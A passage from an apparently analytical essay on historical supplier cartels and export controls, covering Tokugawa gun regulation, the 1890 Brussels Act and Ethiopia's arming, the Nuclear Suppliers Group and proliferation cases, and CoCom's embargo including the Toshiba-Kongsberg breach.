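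Enomoto counts David Howell among the historians outside Japan who have refuted Perrin and studied how people used guns in this period. For most of the period, villagers regarded guns as farm tools for scaring off or shooting the boar and deer that ruined their crops. The authorities tolerated that use and severely punished other uses. An ordinance of 1610 threatened to wipe out an entire village if its people used bows, spears or firearms in a dispute over land or water. Peasants who brought guns to a protest usually fired them as signals, and lords usually did not fire on peasants.

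In Tokugawa Japan, each domain kept a register of guns and formally owned them, while the village decided who could use them. One village refused to renew a man's permission because his neighbours thought him selfish, and gave the gun to someone they trusted. Villages also had to tell the domain when they wanted to repair or replace a gun. The records show that people did not always obey, but on the whole the authorities seem to have known a good deal about where the guns were. Their supply-side control was strong on tracking guns and setting conditions for their use, but they hardly tried to deny people access to them.

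The government was stricter with production. It harshly restricted unauthorised gunmaking, according to MLIT's *Guns as Status Symbols*, while authorised smiths went on supplying its arsenals. Sources disagree about how much this mattered. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, a blog post by lupusyonderboy (2021), quotes the scholar Alexander Astroth, who thinks the Tokugawa deliberately ended gunmaking and innovation in the seventeenth century and denies that peace had made guns irrelevant. "Ended" is too strong, since the arsenals kept buying guns and villagers kept replacing theirs. Engelsberg Ideas' *Inventing the Samurai* instead dates a decline in the production of arms and armour to the end of the 1637–38 uprising, the last major battle of the period. Armour declined along with weapons, which points to falling demand, but a government that had just won a civil war also had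 good reason to keep its former rivals from rearming.

In Tokugawa Japan, a lord who wanted to rearm in secret had few possible suppliers. Authorised smiths answered to the government, and from 1639 the only Europeans allowed to trade with Japan were the Dutch, whose ships had to use a port under government supervision. In those same years, Dutch traders were selling muskets to the Mohawks in defiance of their own colony's law. In Japan, however, a trader who broke the rules risked losing access to the whole country, with no rival port where he could trade instead.

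### The Brussels Act and the arming of Ethiopia

On 2 July 1890, seventeen governments signed a treaty in Brussels to suppress the African slave trade and restrict the sale of guns and alcohol. The signatories included Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Belgium, Portugal, Russia and the United States, so the treaty covered most of the states whose factories or merchants could supply modern rifles. Its stated reason for controlling firearms, in the text reprinted in the U.S. Statutes at Large as *General Act—Slave Trade*, was their role in slave raids and local wars. The controls also helped the colonial powers keep modern weapons from people whose land they were conquering.

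The ban covered Africa between the 20th parallel north and the 22nd parallel south, roughly from the Sahara to the southern edge of today's Zimbabwe, along with islands up to 100 nautical miles offshore. Inside this zone the parties agreed to prohibit imports of firearms and ammunition, subject to exceptions that each colonial government would manage under common rules:

- Importers had to deposit all guns and powder in a warehouse under government supervision.
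- Officials had to refuse to release rifles, magazine guns and breech-loaders for general sale. Colonial forces could have them, and so could travellers and other individuals who gave guarantees, in which case officials marked the weapon and issued a permit for up to five years at a time.
- Dealers could sell flintlock muskets without rifling, and ordinary gunpowder, but not in regions where the slave trade continued. Every six months they had to report where their goods had gone and what they had left.

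The exception for flintlocks made the agreement easier to keep, because merchants could go on selling them to African customers. Flintlocks had been the best weapon available to the Mohawks in the 1640s, but by 1890 an army that carried them stood little chance against one with magazine rifles. The signatories therefore gave up only part of the market, as nuclear exporters do when they sell reactors but withhold enrichment plants.

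Enforcement was weak. The parties promised to exchange information about the arms trade and the permits they issued, which could help to expose a breach, but they created no inspectors to check one another's ports and no penalty for a government that ignored the rules. Each had to adopt punishments for smugglers under its own law, or merely propose them to its legislature. The ban applied only "so far as the present state of their frontiers permits", a large concession because colonial governments often controlled little of the territory they claimed. The arms rules were to last twelve years and then continue for two years at a time unless a party gave notice. The signatories later worried even about the trade in flintlocks, and a 1908 agreement suspended sales of every kind of firearm to Africans in one part of the zone for four years (FCDO, 1908).

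Ethiopia lay inside the zone but was an independent state with its own army. It was not an original signatory, but its emperor, Menelik II, managed to join the Act later, according to a work cited in Wikipedia's *Brussels Conference Act of 1890*. Membership gave him a claim, on paper, to import rifles under a treaty meant to keep them out of Africa. This mattered because Ethiopia had no coast. Article X barred coastal powers from refusing passage to weapons bound for another member's inland territory, provided that the member's government declared that they were for its own authorities and not for sale. A coastal power could suspend such shipments temporarily if it feared for its own safety.

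Menelik also had rival suppliers. Italy, which held the Red Sea coast to his north, gave him weapons around the time of their 1889 treaty, when it hoped to make Ethiopia a protectorate. French traders sold him more through France's colony on the Gulf of Aden. When Menelik rejected the Italian claim and the two countries moved towards war, Italy could close its own ports but not the French one. France had little reason to give up the trade for Italy's security, since the two competed in the region and a well-armed Ethiopian army did not threaten France. That army destroyed an Italian invasion force at Adwa on 1 March 1896.

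Adwa illustrates a weakness in any cartel whose members fear different buyers. Italy had armed Menelik to gain influence over him, and when that policy failed, it needed help from a rival that had no stake in the result. The battle is an imperfect measure of how well the Act worked, because Menelik had bought some of his weapons before it took effect.

### Peace, geography and demand

Control was weakest where suppliers were most independent of one another, as the theory predicts. But these places differed in much more than the number of suppliers, and Japan had advantages that no colonial government could have copied.

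Peace was probably the most important reason the Tokugawa could control guns. Before unification, villages had needed weapons against bandits and aggressive neighbours. Under the Tokugawa, they could usually rely on their domain for protection, and the lords had no wars to fight. The Haudenosaunee, their neighbours and Menelik had no such protection. Buyers who expect to face armed enemies will pay a great deal for guns, and the profit can tempt traders to risk hanging. Control may have been easy in Japan because fewer people urgently wanted guns for fighting. The causes are hard to separate, since the government's control of weapons also helped to keep the peace.

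Geography also made guns easier to control in Japan than in North America or Africa. Japan's rulers could watch foreign ships at a few harbours, whereas guns entered North America along the Atlantic, the Gulf of Mexico, Hudson Bay and the Pacific coast, and travelled inland by river. The African coast was divided among the governments whose cooperation the Brussels Act required.

The rules also differed in how much they allowed. Japanese villagers wanted guns mostly to protect their crops, and were allowed to have them for that. The Brussels Act let Africans buy muskets but not the rifles that mattered in war, and the early colonial bans allowed no guns. A government that permits the most common use leaves smugglers fewer customers, so the Tokugawa record is weak evidence of how well the shogunate could have enforced a complete ban.

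Japan's later history suggests that control depended heavily on demand. In the nineteenth century, illegal guns spread as more people lost their land and some became outlaws, and from the 1840s villagers increasingly saw guns as weapons against other people. This began before Western powers forced the country's ports open, when the reasons for wanting a gun had changed much more than the number of suppliers.

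## Nuclear exports: open competition until 1974, then a suppliers' group

Japanese smiths could copy a musket soon after they first saw one, but a nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to make. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope that a bomb requires, and an enrichment plant raises that share. Plutonium forms inside any reactor that runs on uranium, and a reprocessing plant separates it chemically from the used fuel. Without either kind of plant, a country can use reactors to generate electricity but cannot make bomb material. Exporters have therefore argued mostly about who may buy these plants and what conditions to attach to reactor sales.

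### From monopoly to Atoms for Peace

In 1946 the United States was the only country with the bomb, and its leaders wanted to keep it that way. The Atomic Energy Act of that year sharply restricted nuclear cooperation with other countries, including Britain and Canada, America's partners in the wartime bomb project. An American government report had just concluded that bombs and civilian nuclear power needed the same industry and technology. At the United Nations, Washington and Moscow also discussed an international monopoly over the nuclear trade, but they did not trust each other enough to agree on one.

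The Act bound only Americans. According to Gheorghe, Britain, Canada, France, Norway and Sweden had enough expertise and material in the early Cold War to build their own reactors. They had few qualms about selling nuclear technology and expected the superpowers to deal with any spread of weapons, so each could take the income from a sale and leave restraint to others.

The United States denied other countries nuclear technology until December 1953, when President Dwight Eisenhower launched Atoms for Peace, a programme that offered nuclear assistance to countries that promised not to build a bomb. His administration had the 1946 Act amended the next year, and the United States began selling the technology on conditions. The Soviet Union soon started a similar programme.

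In 1957 the superpowers set up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that buyers kept to the conditions. Its inspectors apply safeguards, which are checks that nobody is diverting nuclear material from civilian to military use. But the agency could inspect only where a government agreed. The Soviet Union and its East European allies refused, fearing that Western powers would exploit the information. Other buyers could also refuse if they found a supplier that did not insist on inspections.

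### India's purchases, 1948–1974

India could buy from both Cold War blocs, and Homi Bhabha, who ran its Atomic Energy Commission from 1948, took advantage of this. In 1951 France signed a cooperation agreement with India and proposed a reactor that the two countries would first study and then build over five years, under French authority. Indian officials told other Western governments that two more countries, which they did not name, might take part. A British official worried that his country was "running a bad third to the French and the Americans". In 1955 Britain gave India the design of a research reactor, APSARA, which used enriched uranium. Bhabha considered this better than the natural uranium in the French design, and Britain also left India more control over the technology.

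Canada supplied a second research reactor, CIRUS, which mattered more for the bomb. The United States contributed ten tons of heavy water, which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium, so India did not depend on other countries for enriched fuel. Reactors of this type are also especially good at making plutonium. American analysts admitted that India might have bought the heavy water elsewhere if it had not needed it so early.

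While the Americans were arranging a research reactor near Bombay, Bhabha accepted an invitation to Moscow for July 1955. Indian officials would not say whether they had reached a deal there. In November they hosted the Soviet leaders Nikita Khrushchev and Nikolai Bulganin. Moscow then proposed a cooperation agreement, and Indian officials made sure the Americans heard how generous the Soviet Union could be. Each superpower also feared that the other would do too little to keep India from building a bomb, which gave both another reason to sell. American firms eventually built India's first nuclear power stations, on better financial terms than Moscow would have offered.

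An American company, Vitro International, also worked on the design of India's reprocessing plant at Trombay. Roberta Wohlstetter, an analyst cited by Gheorghe, found that this work apparently required no US government licence. India produced its first plutonium in 1964, which made it what Gheorghe calls a hedger, a country that could build a bomb at short notice but has no dedicated weapons programme.

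China tested a bomb in October of that year, which gave India a strong reason to want one. India refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which offers countries help with civilian nuclear energy if they agree not to acquire nuclear weapons. It had also resisted international inspection of its imported facilities, preferring a separate arrangement with each supplier. In May 1974 it exploded a device containing plutonium from CIRUS. The government called the test peaceful, although its leaders understood that a peaceful nuclear explosive was essentially the same as a nuclear weapon.

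Competition among suppliers explains only part of this. India clearly used rival offers to get APSARA and its power stations, but a careless monopolist could also have made the mistakes of supplying CIRUS and letting Vitro work on the reprocessing plant. According to the Canadian records that Gheorghe cites, CIRUS came as aid under the Colombo Plan, a development programme. Vitro's work went ahead because no American licensing rule seems to have covered it.

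### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

The Indian test alarmed governments partly because they expected many similar sales. China, Italy, Pakistan, South Africa and West Germany had become suppliers, and France hoped to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to Iran, Pakistan and South Korea. Since 1970 the main exporters had belonged to the Zangger Committee, an informal body that identified the most dangerous technologies, but they still competed with each other.

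American officials began to work on a stricter arrangement after the test, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) took shape in 1975. The Soviet Union and Britain supported it. France and West Germany, which had large contracts at stake, joined only under pressure from Washington and Moscow. In January 1976 the group adopted guidelines with two main provisions:

- Members should not sell enrichment or reprocessing plants to countries that did not already have them. If a member did so anyway, the buyer had to accept intrusive IAEA inspections.
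- Members could go on selling reactors, but under safeguards.

The guidelines are not legally binding, so each government must write them into its own export rules. At first they also left a large gap, because a buyer could accept inspectors at an imported reactor and keep them out of a plant it had built itself. In 1978 the United States began to demand safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear facilities. The NSG did not do the same until 1992, after the discovery of a secret weapons programme in Iraq.

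Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) gives some reason to think that continuing to sell reactors was fairly safe. Miller counts 28 countries that had a power reactor operating or under construction at some point between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued nuclear weapons. From 1954 to 2000, a country with a working power reactor had a 0.17% chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, compared with 0.25% for a country without one. If reactors under construction are also counted, the chance is higher for countries with reactors, at 0.51% compared with 0.20%. But the 0.51% represents only about four cases, and the difference shrinks greatly once Miller allows for wealth and industrial capacity.

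Miller's explanation is that a civilian programme makes a secret military one easier to discover, because it involves foreign firms, visible buildings and usually inspectors. It also leaves a country more exposed to sanctions. When he wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and 11 of those belonged to the NSG. Because buyers depend on imported fuel, suppliers can enforce conditions long after they sell a reactor.

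However, Miller excludes research reactors such as CIRUS. His findings support the NSG's decision to keep selling power reactors, but they have little bearing on sales of research reactors, the kind that had helped India most.

### South Korea and Romania

South Korea began seeking a nuclear weapon in 1969, when President Richard Nixon announced that America's allies would have to do more for their own defence. It approached Canada for heavy-water reactors and France for a reprocessing plant. American intelligence estimated that South Korea could have a weapon within ten years.

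The United States first offered South Korea a reprocessing centre shared by several countries as an alternative to the French plant. South Korean officials welcomed this as a chance to play the suppliers off against each other, so the Americans turned to the suppliers. France promised to withdraw its offer if it received compensation. Canada threatened to withhold its reactors unless South Korea cancelled the French contract. The United States also warned that it would stop financing the reactors it had already sold to South Korea and end all nuclear trade with the country.

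South Korea started to back down in January 1976, the month the NSG adopted its guidelines, so the written rules can hardly have caused the retreat. South Korea gave way to the United States, which it depended on for protection as well as reactors, and which was willing to pay one competing supplier and enlist another. The United States thus acted as the suppliers' outside enforcer. South Korea still built a laboratory outside IAEA safeguards, with American help, where scientists experimented with enrichment. They could not produce enough material for a bomb there, and by 1981 the country had given up the attempt.

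Romania belonged to the Soviet bloc, but Moscow had little success controlling its nuclear purchases. In March 1967 the Romanian prime minister told Soviet leaders that his country was not planning to build nuclear weapons because it could not, and that it probably would if it could. That December the Soviet Union offered a power reactor on condition that Romania use Soviet fuel and return it afterwards, which would have prevented Romania from keeping the plutonium.

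Romania looked for better terms in the West, negotiating with Canada, Italy, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. Canada's offer was so generous that the head of its state nuclear company asked, "Are we that desperate?!" The company won the contract and in 1976 agreed to supply five heavy-water reactors.

Romania also wanted hot cells, shielded chambers in which technicians can extract plutonium from used fuel. In 1978, two years after the NSG adopted its guidelines, it bought them from a French firm that offered a much lower price and less intrusive inspections than an American competitor. Romanian scientists used them to separate plutonium in 1985. Hot cells are laboratory equipment, much smaller in scale than an industrial reprocessing plant, but the group was supposed to end this kind of competition on inspection terms.

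After that purchase Romania stopped buying nuclear technology from the West, because it feared inspections of all its facilities. By the early 1990s it could not get fresh fuel for its research reactors, its Canadian power reactors were still unfinished, and it could not find anyone to help it build a larger reprocessing plant. Gheorghe credits the NSG and American dominance after the Cold War for Romania's decision to confine itself to civilian uses. But a revolution had overthrown the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu in December 1989, and the new government may not have wanted a bomb. The nuclear industry was also shrinking. In 1996 a trade journal reported that more than 80% of the intended suppliers of Romania's programme had left the business.

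### Brazil, Pakistan and the Khan network

Two large contracts tested whether NSG members would give up business they had already won. In June 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight power reactors, plus enrichment and reprocessing plants. France signed a contract in 1976 to build a reprocessing plant in Pakistan. The United States objected to both, and to proposed sales to Iran, South Korea and Taiwan. Miller finds that the United States succeeded at least partly in all five cases, either by preventing the export or by getting stricter safeguards.

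West Germany kept its contract with Brazil, under safeguards, but most of the reactors were never built and the enrichment method proved impractical. Brazil's navy developed centrifuges in a secret programme without international inspectors. France withdrew from the Pakistani contract in 1978. By then Pakistan, which had fought its neighbour India in 1971, was also pursuing enrichment, and it built a bomb without the French plant.

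Pakistan's enrichment programme relied on gas centrifuges, which spin uranium in gaseous form so fast that the heavier atoms move towards the wall. The modern version came from the Soviet Union, where the engineer Gernot Zippe worked on it after the Second World War. Wood, Glaser and Kemp write in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* that American intelligence agents intercepted Zippe after the Soviets released him in 1956, and that he repeated his work at the University of Virginia. This led to new centrifuges in the United States and in the countries behind Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German enrichment company. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for one of Urenco's Dutch subcontractors, took designs home in the mid-1970s.

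Pakistan then became a supplier outside the cartel. Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistani officials have blamed the sales on individuals acting on their own, but Gheorghe notes that experts doubt this because the government had shown interest in exporting centrifuges. She also sees the network's small number of customers as evidence of the NSG's strength, because anyone who bought from an outside supplier risked immediate pressure from the United States and other members.

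R. Scott Kemp, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) nuclear engineer who wrote the Zippe history, draws a very different conclusion from the spread of centrifuges. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that nearly all states could build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or any material that export controls could stop, and that a secret centrifuge plant is extremely difficult to detect. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says he studied 21 centrifuge programmes and spoke to technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. He found that more than a dozen countries had developed the technology independently, and he believes the technical barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s.

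If Kemp is right, the NSG was restricting the sale of enrichment plants just as buyers stopped needing them. Most countries that developed centrifuges, such as Italy and Sweden, still did not build a bomb. Kemp attributes this to their ties with countries that oppose proliferation, to international norms and to the absence of a serious threat. He recommends that governments concentrate on why states want nuclear weapons.

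But Iran, Libya and North Korea all paid for Pakistani technology, which suggests that building a centrifuge without help was slower or harder than buying a design. Export controls may therefore delay a weapons programme that they cannot stop. Libya did not get its enrichment programme working even with Khan's help, and Kemp thinks the country's own political and bureaucratic institutions held it back.

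North Korea is a weaker example of what the network achieved. Gheorghe writes that Pakistani enrichment technology enabled North Korea to become a nuclear-weapon state. But according to Miller, it secretly built a reactor to make plutonium, and by 1992 the IAEA's analysis indicated that it probably already had enough plutonium for one or two bombs. The centrifuges gave it a second source of bomb material.

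### Great-power rivalry and the size of the nuclear club

Gheorghe argues more broadly that relations among the great powers decide whether a nuclear cartel can form. To test this, she compiled a record of the nuclear trade from 1939 to 2014, using sources in eight languages, documents from twenty archives and dozens of interviews. She identified who supplied each of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment or reprocessing plants. She counted a country as a supplier only once it had sold something, and treated each exporting state as a single supplier, however many firms it had.

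| Period | Great powers | Supplier rules | Change in the number of nuclear-weapon states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–74 | Two, in intense rivalry | No effective cartel | 7 more |
| 1975–90 | Two, in milder rivalry | NSG | 2 more |
| 1991–2014 | One | Stronger NSG | None: North Korea joined and South Africa left |

In Gheorghe's theory, rival great powers struggle to coordinate their export rules and have reasons to undermine each other's. A cartel should therefore be weak when their rivalry is intense, stronger when it eases, and strongest when one power dominates, because that power can pressure all the suppliers by itself. She expects weapons to spread fastest when several great powers compete intensely, but her data contain no such period.

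The figure of seven for the first period makes the later slowdown look larger than it was, because it includes the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, none of which got the bomb by buying nuclear technology abroad. The Americans built theirs during the war with British and Canadian help, and the Soviet Union relied heavily on spies and on captured German scientists and facilities. Britain tested its first bomb in 1952, before Atoms for Peace. In the 21 years from 1954 to 1974, there were four new nuclear-weapon states: France, China, Israel and India. At that rate, about three more would be expected in 1975–90 and four or five in 1991–2014, but there were two and one. The fall after the Cold War is therefore considerable, but the fall after the creation of the NSG could easily be chance.

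The four also obtained their technology in different ways. China got most of its foreign help from the Soviet Union, and Israel secretly built a reactor and a reprocessing plant with French help. Of the four, India is the clearest example of a buyer that made several suppliers compete.

The record of sales is better evidence that the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) worked than the number of nuclear-weapon states is. Transfers of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell steeply after 1975, and the few that the NSG has approved since 1991 went openly to countries that already had such technology. The number of countries seeking nuclear weapons, or the ability to build them quickly, also fell, from twelve in the late 1970s to one, Saudi Arabia, by 2014.

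In a review of Gheorghe's article, Early (2020) accepts these trends but offers two other explanations. One is the growth of treaties and norms against nuclear weapons, beginning with the NPT and later including nuclear-weapon-free zones and a United Nations requirement that every country adopt export controls. The other is that suppliers did not fully understand in the 1950s which technologies were safe to share, and learned from the Indian test. Having learned this, they would remain cautious even if relations among the great powers got worse.

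The 1980s seem to support Early on this point. Gheorghe treats 1975 to 1990 as a period of milder rivalry, but US-Soviet relations deteriorated badly after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. Even so, the two superpowers ran the NSG together without interruption for the rest of the Cold War, according to the nuclear analyst Mark Hibbs, whom Gheorghe quotes. Their common interest in restricting other countries was evidently strong enough to keep the arrangement going while they competed over almost everything else.

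Gheorghe's 2026 book, *Market of Doom*, applies her three periods to a history in which more than thirty states sought the bomb and ten obtained it. It describes Brazil and Iraq as latecomers who faced united suppliers. Iraq is an awkward example because, as Miller notes, it acquired enrichment technology largely without other countries noticing after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. It was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the Gulf War ended the programme in 1991.

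The United States no longer dominates the nuclear market. *The rise of the autocratic nuclear marketplace* (2022) reports that construction began on 33 exported power reactors after 2000, of which the United States supplied four and Russia and China together supplied 19. The article also argues that American dominance after the Cold War encouraged Russia to compete harder for nuclear contracts, as a relatively safe way to gain influence abroad. A single great power may therefore find it easier to police sensitive technology but face more competition in reactor sales, where suppliers can still compete by offering buyers looser inspections.

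Members have also begun to make exceptions to the NSG's rules for friendly countries. China has supplied nuclear technology to Pakistan, which has not signed the NPT, although the group forbids such sales. Choi observes that the United States lifted its own ban on civilian nuclear trade with India without requiring India to sign the treaty. India and Pakistan both want to join the NSG, but its decisions must be unanimous, and China has opposed India's admission.

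Saudi Arabia may benefit from these divisions. It bought a research reactor from Argentina in 2015 after getting suppliers to compete, and it has since sought power reactors and enrichment technology. The strictest American agreements require the buyer to give up enrichment and reprocessing. When Gheorghe wrote in 2019, China had not said whether it would demand anything similar, and she feared that the United States and Russia would relax their terms to avoid losing the contract. Early suggested that a sharp increase in sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology within 10 to 20 years would favour her theory over his alternatives, so no verdict is possible before 2030.

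## CoCom: Western export controls on the Soviet bloc, 1949–1994

While Washington and Moscow were cooperating to limit nuclear exports, the United States and its allies were trying to keep other advanced technology from the Soviet Union. They worked through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which they set up in 1949 and disbanded in 1994. It brought together the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan, and had seventeen members by 1989. CoCom started with better prospects than most suppliers' cartels, because its members made most of the technology that the Soviet Union wanted and nearly all of them had military alliances against it.

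### An agreement without a treaty

Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, describes CoCom as a gentlemen's agreement with no legal force. The informality suited governments that did not want to publicize their discrimination against Soviet-bloc trade, and secrecy protected them from opponents at home. Delegates met in Paris to negotiate three lists of controlled goods, covering nuclear items, munitions, and dual-use industrial goods such as computers and machine tools. Any member could veto an addition.

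Each government then applied the lists through its own law, licensed its own exporters and prosecuted its own offenders. CoCom could not penalise a member that ignored a decision, and it was poorly equipped to notice. It had about a dozen permanent staff and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year, and before 1976 it had no computer or military advisers.

A member that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc could ask for an exception on the grounds that it no longer mattered militarily or was unlikely to have a military use. All the other members had to agree, normally within 18 days. Governments could decide by themselves on the less sensitive half of the industrial list. To prevent diversion, an importing country's government could certify that the goods had arrived and that nobody would re-export them without its approval. Sweden, Austria and Switzerland were outside CoCom, and Soviet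 buyers obtained controlled goods through all three.

The United States tried to make up for CoCom's lack of penalties. Under the Battle Act of 1951, it could withhold aid from countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, a serious threat while Western Europe was rebuilding. It was also the only member to control re-exports. A foreign company sometimes needed a licence from Washington to re-export American goods or to export its own products containing American parts. In 1970, for example, Britain had to ask permission to sell computers with American components to a Soviet physics institute. President Nixon approved the sale, with safeguards, over the objections of the Defense Department.

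These rules gave the United States some of the power of a chokepoint, but they annoyed its allies. Europeans thought the rules infringed their sovereignty, and when American officials were slow to approve an allied sale, the allies suspected them of protecting American competitors.

### Why the allies were tempted to sell

The allies accepted a broad embargo during the Korean War, when they suspected that the Soviet Union was preparing for a general war. After the armistice of 1953 that fear receded, and CoCom shortened its lists in 1954, 1957 and 1958. The United States did not shorten its own list to match. By the late 1980s the American list had 214 categories of goods, and only 124 of them were also on CoCom's.

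Western Europe had more to lose from an embargo than the United States did. According to Wrubel, trade with the East made up 1.7% of American exports in the early 1980s but 2–6% of the total trade of the larger European countries. These shares were small, but some firms depended heavily on Soviet orders. Many European governments also believed that trade would improve relations with Moscow, and that economic warfare might provoke the Soviet Union, whose army was much closer to them than to the United States. They therefore placed less value than the Americans did on denying goods to the Soviet bloc, and gave up more to do so.

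A dispute in 1976 showed how this could hurt a supplier that followed the rules. The Cyril Bath Company, an American toolmaker, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The American government refused at first, but later asked CoCom for an exception because the Soviets could get similar presses from France. France had exported its presses without consulting CoCom and never admitted it. CoCom turned down the American request because, officially, there was no French sale to match.

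But the United States also used exceptions freely during détente, the easing of East–West relations in the 1970s. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, report that CoCom members' exceptions reached thousands a year. One let the American firm Bryant Grinder sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped them improve missile guidance. As the United States asked for more exceptions, the other members did too.

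In the early 1980s, American pressure was no longer enough to make the allies comply. European companies had contracts to help build a gas pipeline from Siberia, which CoCom's rules allowed. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the Reagan administration extended its sanctions to American-owned subsidiaries abroad and then to European companies working on the pipeline. European governments told their firms to ignore the sanctions and honour the contracts. Even Margaret Thatcher, a close ally of Reagan, complained that Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend". Thirty years earlier, the United States could have threatened to cut off aid, but by then it could only impose penalties, which its allies were prepared to defy.

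### The Toshiba–Kongsberg case

CoCom's most famous breach began with a leak from the US Navy. A spy ring led by John Walker told the Soviet Union that the Americans could track its submarines by the noise of their propellers. Quieter propellers need smoother, more precisely shaped blades, so the Soviets looked to the West for machines that could cut them. In 1980 a trade organisation called Tekmashimport approached a small Japanese trading company with offices in Moscow. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case* links Tekmashimport to the KGB, the Soviet security service. The Japanese company brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics group Toshiba.

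Toshiba Machine sold the Soviets eight advanced milling machines in 1983 and 1984, in a deal worth about $17 million. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms manufacturer, supplied the computer controls. CoCom's rules prohibited the sale, so the exporters hid what they were selling. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, explain that the Japanese trade ministry registered the machines as older models that were not on CoCom's lists, while its Norwegian counterpart listed the controls as spare parts for a civilian plant. The machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad.

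Toshiba Machine had turned down earlier Soviet requests, but according to Lind and Mastanduno, it reconsidered after learning that French firms were already selling the Soviets similar equipment in violation of CoCom's rules. France later defended those sales by arguing that its machines only slightly exceeded the permitted limits and that CoCom did not work very well anyway.

Lind and Mastanduno date the discovery to 1987, when American intelligence analysts noticed unusually advanced propellers on Soviet submarines and an investigation traced them to the two companies. That was about four years after the first sales. A price cartel that took so long to notice cheating would have to be far smaller than CoCom, which had sixteen members. CoCom therefore had to rely much more on a shared fear of the Soviet Union than on the risk of getting caught.

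Toshiba Machine's parent company, Toshiba, said it had known nothing about the sales and hired lawyers to investigate. They found that Toshiba Machine's top management had knowingly authorised the sales, The Christian Science Monitor reported. According to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*, the lawyers' report also said that records had been burned and that the company had stifled employees' warnings.

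The delay also limited the punishment. Japan's three-year limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had expired before the arrests, so prosecutors could bring charges only over parts and software that Toshiba Machine supplied later. A Tokyo court convicted the company and two executives on those charges, according to the Los Angeles Times report *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*.

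The American response was potentially much more expensive. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that in July 1987 Congress was considering a ban of two to five years on Toshiba's televisions, computers and other products. The group had annual sales of $13 billion, so the ban could have cost it far more than the $17 million contract was worth. Congress passed a milder law in 1988, which for three years banned imports from Toshiba Machine and excluded the parent company from American government contracts.

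It is less clear how much the machines quietened Soviet submarines. The Pentagon, which was campaigning for tighter controls, claimed that they had made the submarines harder to detect, and Lind and Mastanduno write that NATO's sensors could not track those with the new propellers. Toshiba replied that the Soviets already had French equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times report *Toshiba: Soviets Already Had Technology*. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the earlier French sales make the claim plausible. Propellers are only one source of a submarine's noise, and Walker's information would have helped Soviet designers whatever tools they used. The milling machines probably contributed to the improvement, but the evidence does not show that they were the only cause.

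### The foreign-availability test in practice

American exporters had long complained that controls cost them sales without keeping anything from the Soviets. Congress responded in 1969 by telling the government to take foreign availability into account. From 1977 it told the President not to control products available abroad unless national security required it. The Export Administration Act of 1979 kept this test, and amendments in 1985 created an office in the Commerce Department to apply it. If the President overrode a finding that a product was available abroad, the control could stay for at most 18 months while the government negotiated with the other supplying countries, and it lapsed if the talks failed.

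Few controls ended this way. GAO's *Export Controls* (1988), a report by the auditors who work for Congress, counted 35 assessments that the Commerce Department had begun by July 1987. It had completed nine:

- Two led to the removal of controls, on automatic saws for cutting silicon wafers and on a type of infrared detector.
- In three, including one on floppy disks, the department decided that the existing rules did not require a licence anyway.
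- In the other four, it found no foreign availability.

The completed assessments took 16 months on average, although the target was 90 days, and one unfinished case had been open for almost four years. GAO found that foreign manufacturers' confidential information was hard to get and that the Commerce Department was reluctant to publish a decision when the Defense Department disagreed. Commerce officials told the auditors that Defense often disputed findings in favour of decontrol but had never disputed a finding against it. Products stayed under control while the departments argued, so Defense could delay decontrol by prolonging the dispute.

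CoCom membership added a further delay. Once the Commerce Department had found that wafer saws were available abroad, American firms could sell them freely within the West almost immediately. Sales to the Soviet bloc had to wait another eight months while the government asked its CoCom partners to agree. Consulting them protected the common rules, but meanwhile the foreign supplier had no competition in the Soviet market.

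The test may have had more effect after GAO's count. By January 1988 the department had also removed controls on certain ship propellers and a herbicide, and had found foreign availability for two kinds of machine tool. Later that year Congress ruled out national-security controls on products with comparable foreign versions, according to Gallagher and colleagues. Today's test has at least one large gap, because Bureau of Industry and Security rules exempt from it encryption products that the government moved off its munitions list in 1996.

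### How much the embargo slowed the Soviet Union

If CoCom's purpose was to prevent the Soviet Union from becoming a military rival, it plainly failed. It may have been more successful at delaying Soviet military progress. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Philip Hanson, whose 1981 study Lind and Mastanduno call authoritative, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development.

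The estimates in years deserve little confidence. In 1985 American officials said that the lead in microelectronics had been 10–12 years in the mid-1970s and that Soviet acquisitions had since cut it to 4–6 years. That earlier lead is at least twice as long as the one Mountain described only a few years later. The two estimates may have covered different parts of the industry, but both came from officials with an interest in the result, since Mountain was defending a programme he ran and the Pentagon in the 1980s wanted stricter controls. Even an accurate figure would not show how much of the lead was due to the embargo.

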